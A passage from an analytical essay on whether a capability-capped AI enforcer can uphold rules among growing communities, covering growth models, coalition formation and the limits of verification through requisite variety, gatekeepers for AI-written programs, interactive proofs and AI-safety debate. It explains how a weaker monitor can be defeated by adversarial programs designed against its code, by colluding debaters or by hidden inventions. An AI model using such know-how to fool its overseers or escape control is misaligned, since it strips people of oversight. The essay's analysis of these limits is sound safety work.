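| 1,000 | 230 years | 23 years | 10 years | 33.30 years |
| 1,000,000 | 461 years | 46 years | 20 years | 33.33 years |

In the last column, going from a thousandfold lead to a millionfold one buys about twelve days.

The equation has to fail at some point because nothing real becomes infinite, but it may fail too late to help the enforcer. Davidson finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could both double within weeks. If growth accelerated to one doubling every four weeks and then stayed at that rate, a community would still grow a thousandfold in under a year.

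Whether growth would accelerate like this is disputed, and Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed it up much. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In the first loop, advances in one research field help the others. In the second, higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50 per cent that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress, 65 per cent that better chip technology alone could, and 80 per cent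 that making more chips alone could.

Acceleration can also be mild enough for the size of the lead to matter. Suppose the growth rate rises by only 7 per cent, instead of doubling, each time the community's capability doubles. Starting from 3 per cent growth, a thousandfold lead then lasts 166 years and a millionfold lead 250. No lead, however large, can last beyond about 333 years, but designers with a millionfold lead would have generations to anticipate its end.

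### Growth that levels off

No community can grow at a steady rate for as long as the proposals for the long-term future are meant to last. At 3 per cent a year, a community would multiply its capability by about 10^130 in 10,000 years, but the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms.

Growth comes mainly from new inventions and from acquiring more matter and energy, and both sources run out. At technological maturity, almost nothing useful is left to invent, so only the second source remains. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a community that began with all of Earth's sunlight could increase its energy supply about a billionfold without leaving the solar system. It would reach that limit in 690 years at 3 per cent annual growth, or in 30 years if its supply doubled yearly. Expanding to other stars wouldn't restore the old pace, because the volume within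 reach grows only with the cube of time, even at the speed of light. After a thousand years of expansion at that speed, the volume would be growing by 0.3 per cent a year.

Growth may also slow for ordinary economic reasons. An older report on explosive growth by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving puts the probability that the world economy will be doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100 at 25 per cent or more. At that pace, a thousandfold lead would last about 500 years.

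Suppose a community's capability follows an S-curve, starting at close to 3 per cent growth and flattening out at 2,000 times its original level. An enforcer with a thousandfold lead is outmatched after 253 years, only slightly later than under steady growth. Doubling the enforcer's cap, which gives it a two-thousandfold lead, would delay this by 23 years under steady growth, but on the S-curve the community would never overtake it.

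Only a ceiling above the plateau holds without further action. Setting one is difficult because nobody knows how high the plateau is, and a ceiling even slightly below it eventually fails. In the same example, an enforcer with a lead of 1,900 lasts about 350 years before failing like the others. The designers would also have to build an enforcer close to the limits of what physics allows, which gives up most of the protection a cap was supposed to provide.

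For most designs, therefore, the dangerous period is before the community reaches technological maturity. Designers who fix the cap early will base it on early technology, and the community may pass it while much is still left to invent. If they wait until maturity, somebody has to keep the peace in the meantime, but both sides can then draw on the same technologies, and the contest depends mainly on how much energy and matter each controls. An enforcer with a guaranteed share of a star's output could then keep its position indefinitely, provided the cap on its intelligence still let it use what that share could power.

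### More copies at the same level

A partial cap might avoid the problem by limiting the intelligence of each copy of the enforcer but not the number of copies. For example, the communities could fund the enforcer with 1 per cent of their output, much as Alexander's colonies fund UniGov's army, so the number of copies would grow with their wealth.

How far this helps depends on what an extra copy adds. Let the enforcer's effective capability grow in proportion to the number of copies raised to the power a. At a = 1, doubling the copies doubles its capability, and at a = 0 extra copies add nothing. If the number of copies and the community's capability both grow at rate g, the enforcer's lead shrinks at (1 − a)g, and the crossing time becomes

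t = ln(M) / ((1 − a) × g)

If the enforcer starts with a thousandfold lead and growth is 3 per cent a year, the community catches up after 230 years at a = 0, 460 years at a = 0.5 and 2,300 years at a = 0.9. At a = 1, where the enforcer's copies add up perfectly, the community never catches up as long as its capability grows no faster than its output. If its AI systems are also becoming more intelligent, it can overtake the enforcer even then.

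For some enforcement tasks, *a* is probably close to 1. A community with a hundred times as many docks needs about a hundred times as many inspectors, and they don't need exceptional ability to notice a warship. Extra copies also help the enforcer hold launch sites and survive an attack, but they may add very little to its ability to recognise what an unfamiliar machine does.

Some people expect that adding more AI systems will help a lot, even with difficult intellectual work. *AI 2040* describes AI systems held at the level of top human experts while their population doubles once or twice a year. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led work on the scenario, says it seems plausible that a billion aligned human-level AI systems, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could work out how to align a superintelligence within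 a few years. If he is right, an enforcer made of such systems could solve many problems that no single copy could solve quickly. But this is a guess about research, where the workers can try again after a mistake, while an inspector may have to identify a weapon before someone uses it.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses a standard economic model in which production is a long list of necessary tasks multiplied together, so skipping one ruins the result however well the others are done. If the same formula applies to enforcement, and extra copies improve three quarters of the tasks but do nothing for the rest, then a is 0.75 and the thousandfold lead lasts about 920 years.

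Even this calculation is generous to the enforcer, because the formula lets a surplus on some tasks partly offset weak performance on another. A customs service that can't recognise a weapon gains nothing from opening more crates. For a rule that depends on recognition, a is near zero, and the crossing time goes back to about 230 years. The essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* makes a similar point about computers: people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but "weak links" elsewhere in their work have kept their productivity from rising as much.

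The levy's weakness is that somebody has to collect it. A community strong enough to refuse payment can shrink the enforcer's budget just when the enforcer most needs more copies.

### One community pulling ahead

The framework's crossing time depends on its fastest-growing member. A framework that invites people to live in very different ways will produce very different growth rates, so the relative sizes of its communities will change. In RAND's simulations of 2025 to 2045, economies that adopt autonomous AI agents grow an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than those that limit AI to tools, and end up nearly four times larger. (Compounding 3.8 points for twenty years gives only a little over double, so the fourfold figure presumably reflects some very fast runs.) Reinvesting more also speeds growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* compares two automated economies of equal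 size, one that reinvests everything and one that reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much.

With steady growth, the growth rate matters more than the starting size. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models investors who divert part of an economy's output into a fully automated sector. The amount they divert makes the sector larger or smaller at any given time but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

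Under accelerating growth, the larger community also grows faster. In the hyperbolic equation, if one community starts twice the size of another and they don't trade or share technology, the smaller only doubles in the time the larger grows a thousandfold. The larger is then a thousand times the size of the smaller. Davidson calls this the superexponential growth argument. He thinks it is fairly strong but weakened by several things.

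Trade is one of them. A country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the rest if the others trade among themselves, because they form a bloc three times its size. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that level, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden end to trade would be costly, but he thinks a leader could end trade gradually or accept a short slump in return for lasting dominance.

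Davidson is least sure about the effect of copying. Countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions without making them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and the new machines would then spread through those factories. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disputes the need for such an effort, arguing that once AI systems do all the research, no human will know the secrets or be able to leak them. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a sizeable head start, probably years, and nobody attacked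 or embargoed it.

Copying narrows the gap between communities, but it does little for a capped enforcer. Latham-Proença compares an economy that gets a boost from AI immediately with an identical one that gets it ten years later. If the boost builds up to 16 percentage points of growth, the first economy becomes about five times as large as the second. The ratio then stops rising because both are growing equally fast again. A capped enforcer is like a follower whose delay never ends, because it isn't allowed to adopt inventions that would take it above its ceiling. Its gap with the leader therefore keeps widening even while other communities keep up.

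Davidson sees outgrowing the world as a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without aggression towards anyone. He deliberately sets aside whether others would use force to stop it. An enforcer that may only prevent conquest and protect the right to leave would have no violation to act on until the leading community was already too strong for it to stop.

A lead based on better inventions would eventually end at technological maturity, when the leader would have nothing more to discover and the others could catch up. Davidson points out that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources while it was still ahead. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize much more than 60 per cent of those resources. Rules about who may claim unowned energy and matter could therefore matter as much to a capped enforcer's survival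 as the height of its cap.

### What the crossing time leaves out

The formula treats capability as one number that grows at one rate, but a community's abilities grow at different speeds. Its economy might expand by 3 per cent a year while its skill at breaking into computers improves by 30 per cent. If that skill is enough to disable the enforcer, the relevant crossing time is 23 years rather than the 230 implied by economic growth. Conversely, a very rich community might depend on others for some essential part and be unable to fight for long without it.

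A community can also grow richer without becoming better able to resist the enforcer. If it spends its growth on concerts, medicine and early retirement, the growth projections overstate the danger. But heavy industry is easier to convert to weapons, and it makes up most of the automated economy in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*.

A community can redirect its spending much faster than it can grow, so its peacetime spending can make the enforcer's lead look safer than it is. Suppose a community spends 1 per cent of its output on things that would help it resist the enforcer, and the designers calculate the thousandfold lead from that spending. If the community later raises the share to 50 per cent, its power to resist rises fiftyfold as soon as it has converted its factories. This removes 130 of the 230 years it would have needed to close the lead at 3 per cent growth. For a reliable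 crossing time, designers would have to measure the community by what it could mobilise.

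## How innovation escapes a fixed enforcer's understanding

Even with a good estimate of what a community could mobilise, the designers know little about what it might invent. As a community grows, it gains more of what the enforcer already watches, such as ships, factories and computers, so the enforcer's lead shrinks gradually. But even a small community can make an invention that suddenly ends the enforcer's lead on one rule. Suppose ten thousand people find a way to turn ordinary hospital equipment into a weapon. An enforcer a thousand times more capable than they are could shut every hospital in an afternoon, but it sees them buying the equipment, classes the purchases as medical and finds no reason to intervene.

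W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described this sort of blindness in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An observer who cannot tell some of a machine's states apart sees a simpler machine. In one of Ashby's examples, an observer confuses two pairs of states in a five-state machine. The three states he does see still follow one another in a fixed way, so he has no sign that he is missing anything. A cruder observer, who sees only two states, finds that the same state sometimes leads to one result and sometimes to another, so he wants a finer distinction. An enforcer can therefore learn from surprises, such as two hospitals that buy the same equipment and get different results, but it has no clue that it is missing something if everything it sees fits its categories.

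Ashby did not think coarse categories were always a defect. Someone who knows only that the product of two odd numbers is odd, and that any other pairing gives an even product, knows a tiny part of arithmetic, but that part is complete in itself. Similarly, an enforcer can know that no ship has left a planet without knowing what any of the ships can do.

### Learning up to a ceiling

How long an enforcer fails to recognize an invention depends on whether it can learn. If its designers ban every kind of self-modification, including adding new categories, it will only ever look for the weapons they knew about.

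An enforcer that can learn up to a ceiling does better than a fixed one. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a successful regulator, meaning anything that keeps some quantity within bounds, needs a model of what it regulates, and that a brain has to learn by forming such models. The model can leave out much of the detail, as a map does. So an enforcer less capable than the community might still learn enough about the hospital weapon to recognise the next one. If it has a detachment in each of a thousand communities, all of them can learn from a single case.

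This works well against tricks a community has to repeat. It fails if the first use does permanent harm, or if the community moves faster than the enforcer learns. For example, an enforcer that needs six months to understand a new technique will always be late if communities can start using one within three months.

Some inventions will also lie above the ceiling, so that the enforcer cannot model them even after watching them work. Suppose the communities produce a hundred new techniques a year and the enforcer comes to understand 95 of them. After twenty years there are a hundred it doesn't understand. If each has a 2 per cent chance of being usable against a framework rule, the chance that none of them is usable is only about 13 per cent. (The figures are invented, and probably too kind, because later inventions will build on the ones the enforcer missed.)

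### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety puts the problem in terms of counting. A regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must cancel. Ashby introduced the law through a game, which *Ashby Ch 11*, an online retelling of his chapter, reproduces. One player picks a row of a table, the other sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. In this version, the community picks the row and the enforcer picks the column:

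| Community's move | Blockade the port | Seize the laboratory | Open the habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an invasion fleet | peace | conquest | conquest |
| Makes a pathogen | epidemic | peace | epidemic |
| Holds people captive | captivity | captivity | peace |
| Uses a new invention | sabotage | sabotage | sabotage |

No outcome appears twice in any column, so an enforcer that always gives the same response gets a different outcome for each move. With three responses it can keep the peace against the three familiar moves, but the invention adds a fourth. Under Ashby's law, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of moves divided by the number of responses. Four divided by three is more than one, so there must be at least two outcomes, whatever the enforcer chooses. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) gives the same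 law in logarithms, where the division becomes a subtraction. Four moves are 2 bits of variety and three responses are about 1.6, so at least 0.4 bits remain in the outcomes.

A response counts only if the enforcer will use it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates what a system can do from what it will do, and applies the law to what it will do. It also treats variety as multidimensional, including the size and frequency of disturbances. A heating system can fail because it is too weak for a blizzard or because it reacts too slowly. A fourth column that stops the sabotage would not help an enforcer that doesn't recognise sabotage, takes a year to act, or has a mandate that forbids the response.

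An enforcer's success also depends on when it looks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on using AI systems as judges, cites Ashby's result that a regulator sensing only outcomes can at best regulate partially. This applies to an enforcer that waits for a breach. Perfect regulation is possible in principle if the regulator gets its information directly from the disturbance, which is a reason to inspect laboratories as well as borders. One inspection isn't enough, however. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that a one-off audit of AI agents happens once, while the agents keep producing new behaviour, though it presents this as an application of Ashby's law and not as a proof.

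Some writers read the law as a general limit on control. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes it in a discussion of impossibility results relevant to controlling AI. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) extends it to a law of requisite complexity, under which a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. If that were always true, a capped enforcer would fail as soon as a community became more complex than it was. But Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* says that even the familiar version, which requires the controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general", because it leaves out buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without a specific response. The entry's example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids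 poisons in a complicated environment. Empty space between two communities is a buffer for an enforcer, since it weakens many kinds of attack without anyone having to identify them.

The law also bears less on narrow rules than on broad ones, because it counts only disturbances that need different responses. If a planet has one port, a blockade stops a fleet of any design, so ten thousand inventions in shipbuilding count as one disturbance. A rule that no armed ship may leave can therefore survive much innovation. A rule that no community may harm another is much harder to keep enforcing, because a new technology can bring a new kind of harm that needs a new response. Even with a narrow rule, an invention can achieve what the rule was meant to prevent. A community that learns to take over its neighbour's computers remotely can conquer it without sending a ship.

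### Programs that no rulebook can clear

If acting after a breach is too late, the enforcer could demand to see every design in advance. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines the case where this should be easiest. An AI assistant writes small computer programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The rules are fixed, and the gatekeeper can read and test the code with no time limit. One rule simply forbids a certain operation, which Pérez-Acle pictures as opening a safe.

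The gatekeeper's rulebook requires evidence for every approval that a machine can check in a finite time. Watching programs run will eventually reveal every one that opens the safe. But no gatekeeper using such a rulebook can approve every program that never opens the safe without also approving some that do.

The proof uses programs of the form "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". If the puzzle has no solution, the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. To approve exactly the safe programs, an enforcer would have to identify every search that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18, but the conjecture is unproven, so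 nobody knows whether this short program is safe.

Pérez-Acle also shows how large the missed programs need to be. Call a rulebook sound if it never approves an unsafe program. For any sound rulebook of n bits, there is a safe program of n bits plus a constant that it fails to approve. This program searches for evidence that would get it approved, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound rulebook can't contain such evidence, so the search never ends and the program never does anything wrong. The constant matters for short rulebooks. In his demonstrations, checkers of 64 to 409 characters missed programs around 940 characters longer than themselves.

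This is not an argument for a higher cap, because Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper already has unlimited time and a more intelligent one would face the same obstacle. With a longer rulebook, the gatekeeper would approve more programs but still miss one about as long as the rulebook.

Capability matters more if programs have limited memory, because then a checker with enough memory and time can answer any question about them. A checker that is always right about programs using m bits of memory needs more than roughly m bits itself, so a small enforcer cannot give perfect verdicts on much larger machines. Raising the cap wouldn't make perfect verdicts practical, because checking some programs would take on the order of 2^m steps. For a program with only 100 bits of memory, that is about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

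Another of Pérez-Acle's rules requires a program to answer every request eventually. Watching the program cannot even confirm a violation of this rule, because a missing answer may still come. The right to leave has the same weakness if it only obliges a community to release people eventually. A community could hold someone for ten years and still claim that it was about to release them. If the rule set a deadline of thirty days, the enforcer could establish a breach on day thirty-one.

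To see how often ordinary programs are unsafe, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, each 4 to 24 instructions long, and ran them for a fixed number of steps. Of those he could classify, only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

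The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular gatekeeper. Each program obtained the gatekeeper's verdict on its own code and then did the opposite. Pérez-Acle tried eight gatekeepers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the program for the whole time limit was always right. The other seven, including one that stopped halfway, one that scanned the code for the forbidden instruction and one that tossed a coin, were wrong every time. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

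The random programs were tiny, and engineers don't write at random, so the percentages don't carry over to real inventions, but the contrast between random and hostile programs probably does. Most inventors have no interest in fooling an enforcer, and quick checks may handle their work well. A community that wants to break a rule can design inventions to fool the enforcer, and it can study the enforcer for centuries if the enforcer never changes. Building the hostile program requires the gatekeeper's code. Communities would have that code if they were allowed to audit the enforcer for corruption, so the same access would help them outwit an enforcer that hasn't been corrupted.

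### Making the community prove it

An enforcer can refuse to permit an invention until the community proves that it is safe. The enforcer then only has to check the proof, which is often far easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. It could therefore be much less capable than the community and still reach correct verdicts.

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, extend this advantage by letting the checker ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind inspector has two balls that look identical to him, and someone claims that one is red and the other green. The inspector puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the other person can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance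 of getting twenty answers in a row right. The inspector can therefore become confident that the balls differ in a way he can't see, though he still doesn't know whether the difference matters.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power and a supply of random numbers can use an interactive proof to verify a far stronger prover's answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem, however long the solution takes. The result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that interactive proofs can handle.

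The central technique, the sum-check protocol, converts a problem into a claim about an enormous sum. Say a formula has 50 variables, each either 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the total of its values over all combinations. There are about a quadrillion combinations, too many for the checker to add up. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. It asks for a short formula showing how the total depends on the first variable alone, and checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
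2. It replaces the first variable with a random number. The short formula's value at that number becomes the claimed total of a new sum, over the other 49 variables.
3. It repeats this until no variables are left, then calculates one value of the original formula and compares it with the prover's last claim.

A prover who lied about the total has to send a false formula in the first round. A false formula agrees with the true one at only a few points, so unless the checker happens to choose one of them, the prover has to lie again in the next round. The checker catches the last lie by doing its own calculation. If the false and true formulas agree at no more than three points in each round, and the checker chooses from a billion numbers, the prover escapes detection less than once in six million attempts.

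Adding twenty variables multiplies the number of combinations by about a million but adds only twenty rounds to the checker's work. For claims of this kind, an enforcer that had hardly changed could check a community that had grown a millionfold, and the required margin k would be far below 1.

Most of an enforcer's questions are too vague to turn into sums. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate to get a similar advantage where the final decision rests on someone's judgement. Two AI debaters break their dispute into smaller and smaller claims until a weak judge can settle one directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long computer program. One debater says a function returns a wrong value, and the other defends the function step by step. The dispute narrows to which version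 of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

A dishonest debater can exploit this process by splitting an easy question into claims that are too hard for anyone to settle. Its opponent may know the argument has a flaw but be unable to find it. This obfuscated arguments problem appeared in experiments as well as in theory. A 2024 version of debate avoided it by making debaters write out the whole argument, but debate then saves much less work.

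In the 2025 version, one debater, the prover, breaks the problem into claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each claim is. To win, the prover must identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can assign low probabilities and the prover cannot show they are unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator wins against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

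The protocol also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions depend on very small changes in the probabilities. Suppose an argument needs a hundred independent claims all to be true. The conclusion is about 90 per cent likely if each claim is 99.9 per cent likely, but only about 37 per cent likely if each is 99 per cent likely. An estimator who can't tell 99 from 99.9 per cent has no good grounds for accepting the argument, even if it is correct.

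An enforcer would face other problems besides rejected arguments. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, so a capped enforcer could act as the judge but not as the estimator. It would have to recruit a comparably strong AI system, perhaps from a rival community, and the guarantee fails if the two debaters cooperate. The judge must also be right about the small questions it settles. The mathematics can be wrong too. An earlier version of the 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected. An enforcer that adopted the protocol because of that version would have relied on a faulty guarantee.

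### What the enforcer has to refuse

If the enforcer allows only what a community can prove safe, its limited understanding endangers other communities less but hinders inventors more. Some existing software makes this tradeoff. A component of the Linux operating system checks small extension programs before they run and refuses any that it cannot prove safe. Under another scheme, called proof-carrying code, each program comes with its own proof of safety. Pérez-Acle notes that both reject some safe programs.

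The share of programs a checker can classify depends on its method. In one set of experiments, he classified every possible machine with three, four or five internal states and compared the results with a very crude test that approved a machine only if it contained no forbidden operation anywhere. The test never approved an unsafe machine, but it approved only 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. On another easy set, all programs of up to four instructions, better methods certified 98.2 per cent as safe or unsafe. For a rule against leaking a secret, the same methods settled only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose status he could determine.

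Real inventions are vastly larger than these programs, and the most useful ones may be among the hardest to prove safe, since little existing theory covers them. A growing community might find proofs that were once out of reach, so growth could reduce the loss. But requiring proofs only works if inventions reach the enforcer. It can demand a proof for software submitted to shared computers or cargo at a launch site, because both pass through a checkpoint. Someone building a weapon in a hidden laboratory won't apply for permission. And if communities needed permission for research as well as use, the rule would amount to a cap on them.

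Proofs are also poorly suited to many of the dangers an enforcer has to prevent. In Pérez-Acle's model, the forbidden operation is a specified event, and he states that it is not a model of harm. No single instruction in a design means "could be used to conquer a neighbour", so the enforcer would first have to define each danger precisely, including those nobody has thought of yet. It would then have to check that the machine the community builds matches the one in the proof.

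A proof about a physical device depends on facts that only measurement can supply. Nobody can work out from a new microbe's design how it will behave in a human lung unless someone has already measured how similar microbes behave. Without those measurements, the community needs an experiment, which may itself be dangerous. The proof also assumes that the enforcer's physics is correct. In 1900, a chemist could have argued rigorously from the energy stored in chemical bonds that a grapefruit-sized ball of metal could not destroy a city, and an inspector checking every step would have found nothing wrong.

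## How communities combine against the enforcer or leave its reach

A community that can't outgrow or out-invent the enforcer may still defeat it by finding allies. Suppose a framework has 100 communities with a capability of 1 each, an enforcer with a capability of 30, and a required margin, k, of 1. No single community comes close to matching the enforcer, but any 30 together can match it, and all 100 together have more than three times its capability.

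### The coalition arithmetic

As the communities grow, they need fewer allies. The illustrative figures below assume that they all grow at the same pace and the enforcer stays at 30.

| Doublings so far | Capability of each community | Communities needed to match the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 |

At 3 per cent growth a year, one community acting alone would take 113 years to match the enforcer. Two could do it together after 90 years, and eight after 44. A coalition of m equal communities shortens the time by ln(m)/g, where g is the growth rate. A coalition of ten therefore reduces it by 77 years at 3 per cent growth but by less than 8 years at 30 per cent, so if growth is fast enough, a community loses little by waiting until it can act alone.

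The number of communities needed to overcome the enforcer also depends on k. If defence is easy and k is one third, the enforcer can hold off 90 communities at the start and 22 after two doublings. If k is 3, as for rescuing captives from a fortified habitat, 10 communities are enough from the start. They don't have to gather in one place, because an enforcer facing 40 separate breaches at once has less than one unit of capability for each.

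Adding up the strengths of a coalition's members may overstate its power, because allies have separate commands and incompatible equipment, and they argue about who should take the losses. The total may also understate the coalition's power if, for example, one community has ships and another can blind the enforcer's sensors.

### What keeps a coalition from forming

If the enforcer falls, every community that wanted it gone benefits, including those that did nothing. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) made this free-rider problem famous. Suppose a community values freedom from the enforcer at 20 and expects to lose 5 by joining a revolt. On self-interest alone, it should join only if its help raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. One community rarely makes that much difference in a revolt of thirty, but a revolt of two fails if either stays out.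 Growth therefore reduces free riding as well as the number of allies needed. The rebels can reduce it further by agreeing to divide a rich neighbour among those who fought.

That sort of agreement gives the partners a reason to fear each other. A fleet built to fight the enforcer could also invade a neighbouring community, and once the enforcer has gone, nothing prevents the strongest rebel from conquering the rest. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) describes a similar difficulty for the countries that might have challenged the United States after the Cold War. China, Russia, Japan and Germany could not build enough military power to balance the United States without immediately threatening their neighbours, who would then have tried to contain them.

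The plotters also have to organise without the enforcer noticing. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of giving the plan away, a group of thirty will keep the secret 21 per cent of the time, and a group of eight 66 per cent. Brooks and Wohlforth think it very important that any alliance against the United States would have had to form "while America was watching".

They add that several major powers had been American allies for decades and would have lost substantial benefits by changing sides. Some communities will likewise value the enforcer's protection enough to fight for it. If 45 of the 100 communities revolt, 35 side with the enforcer and 20 stay out, the enforcer's side starts with 65 units against 45. At 3 per cent growth, it loses that lead after 37 years, because the rebels outnumber the loyal communities and the enforcer does not grow. If 40 communities join each side, the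 enforcer's 30 units keep its side ahead permanently. The loyal communities eventually do nearly all the fighting, and the enforcer mainly has to raise the alarm and bring them together, which takes far less capability than winning the war.

Loyalty to the enforcer is hard to count on, though. Weak communities have the most reason to defend it because they have the most to fear from conquest. Once a community is strong enough to protect itself, it may see the enforcer only as a source of inspections.

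### When a revolt tips

Much of this reluctance disappears once people expect enough others to join. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone.

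If those were 100 communities, an enforcer that measured their average discontent would find almost no difference between the framework in which all of them revolt and the one in which only one does. It would need to know each community's threshold, and communities have good reason to hide theirs. Such concealment is central to *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran's account of the East European revolutions of 1989. People who detested their governments had pretended to support them because open opposition was dangerous, so neither the rulers nor their opponents knew how little it would take to start a revolution, and almost everyone was surprised when it came. An enforcer could learn just as little about how close communities are to revolt from decades of obedience to the framework rules.

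As communities grow, each has a lower threshold, meaning that fewer others must commit before it will act. Suppose no community will act until it and the others already committed can match the enforcer. At the start, each waits for 29 others. After the communities have doubled in strength twice, each waits for only seven, a group small enough for neighbours to make a deal. A public failure can lower thresholds much faster. If one community seizes a moon and keeps it, all the others learn at once that the enforcer is weaker than they thought.

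Communities might avoid the danger of revolting first by making conditional pledges. Each would promise to revolt if 29 others promised the same, and software they all trusted would keep the pledges secret until 30 had pledged. The enforcer could respond by having loyal communities submit false pledges, so that the revolt would start with far fewer members than it seemed to have. It might also read private messages well enough to estimate communities' real thresholds for revolting, which no government could do in 1989, but only if the framework allows it and the communities' encryption doesn't keep it out.

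### What states have done

No AI enforcer has faced a coalition, so the closest evidence is how states have treated very powerful states. According to balance-of-power theory, states resist a rival that threatens to dominate them. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it finds allies. The communities can do both, but a capped enforcer can do neither if the cap stops it from building up its own strength and nobody wants to be its ally.

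The political scientist Kenneth Waltz warned that if one state becomes too strong, others may arm and pool their efforts against it. *The Security Curve and International Politics* infers from this that the relation between power and security is parabolic, so extra power makes a state safer up to a point and then less safe. If the same is true of AI enforcers, raising an enforcer's capability cap to deter a coalition could instead provoke one.

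*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compared alliances in the European system with alliances in the global maritime system over five centuries. States often formed coalitions against the leading power in Europe but did so much less often at sea. When naval power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

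An enforcer with no territorial ambitions resembles a sea power in this respect. If it only patrols the space between communities and stops invasion fleets, most communities should find it useful and few should feel threatened. The resemblance weakens if it also has to inspect laboratories, audit computers and free captives. The Royal Navy could blockade a French port but couldn't station an inspector in every French factory. An enforcer with armed detachments inside each community looks more like a land power whose troops have already arrived. Limiting its job to the borders makes communities less likely to combine against it, but also makes it easier for one of them to develop a weapon unobserved.

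An enforcer can avoid a coalition by being strong enough, even if it isn't harmless. Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argues that a world with a single superpower is durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was that the United States might stop being involved abroad. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* quotes him as saying that second-tier states have reason to side with the leader "as long as the expected costs of balancing remain prohibitive".

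That condition is a serious problem for a capped enforcer. The United States had an enormous lead and could add to it. By Brooks and Wohlforth's account, it was about to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 biggest spenders combined, using only 3.5 per cent of its economic output. The United States could have mobilised much more if a challenger had appeared. An enforcer at its ceiling has no such reserve. Because everyone knows this, the communities can work out roughly when a revolt will become feasible and comply fully until then.

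Brooks and Wohlforth also point out that coalitions have several times stopped a state from becoming dominant, but that subordinate powers have never joined together to topple one that was already dominant. An enforcer in place before the communities grow would start with the advantage of already being dominant. The evidence is thin, however, because there have been very few chances for such a coalition to form. Brooks and Wohlforth say that no system of sovereign states had ever contained a state as dominant as the United States.

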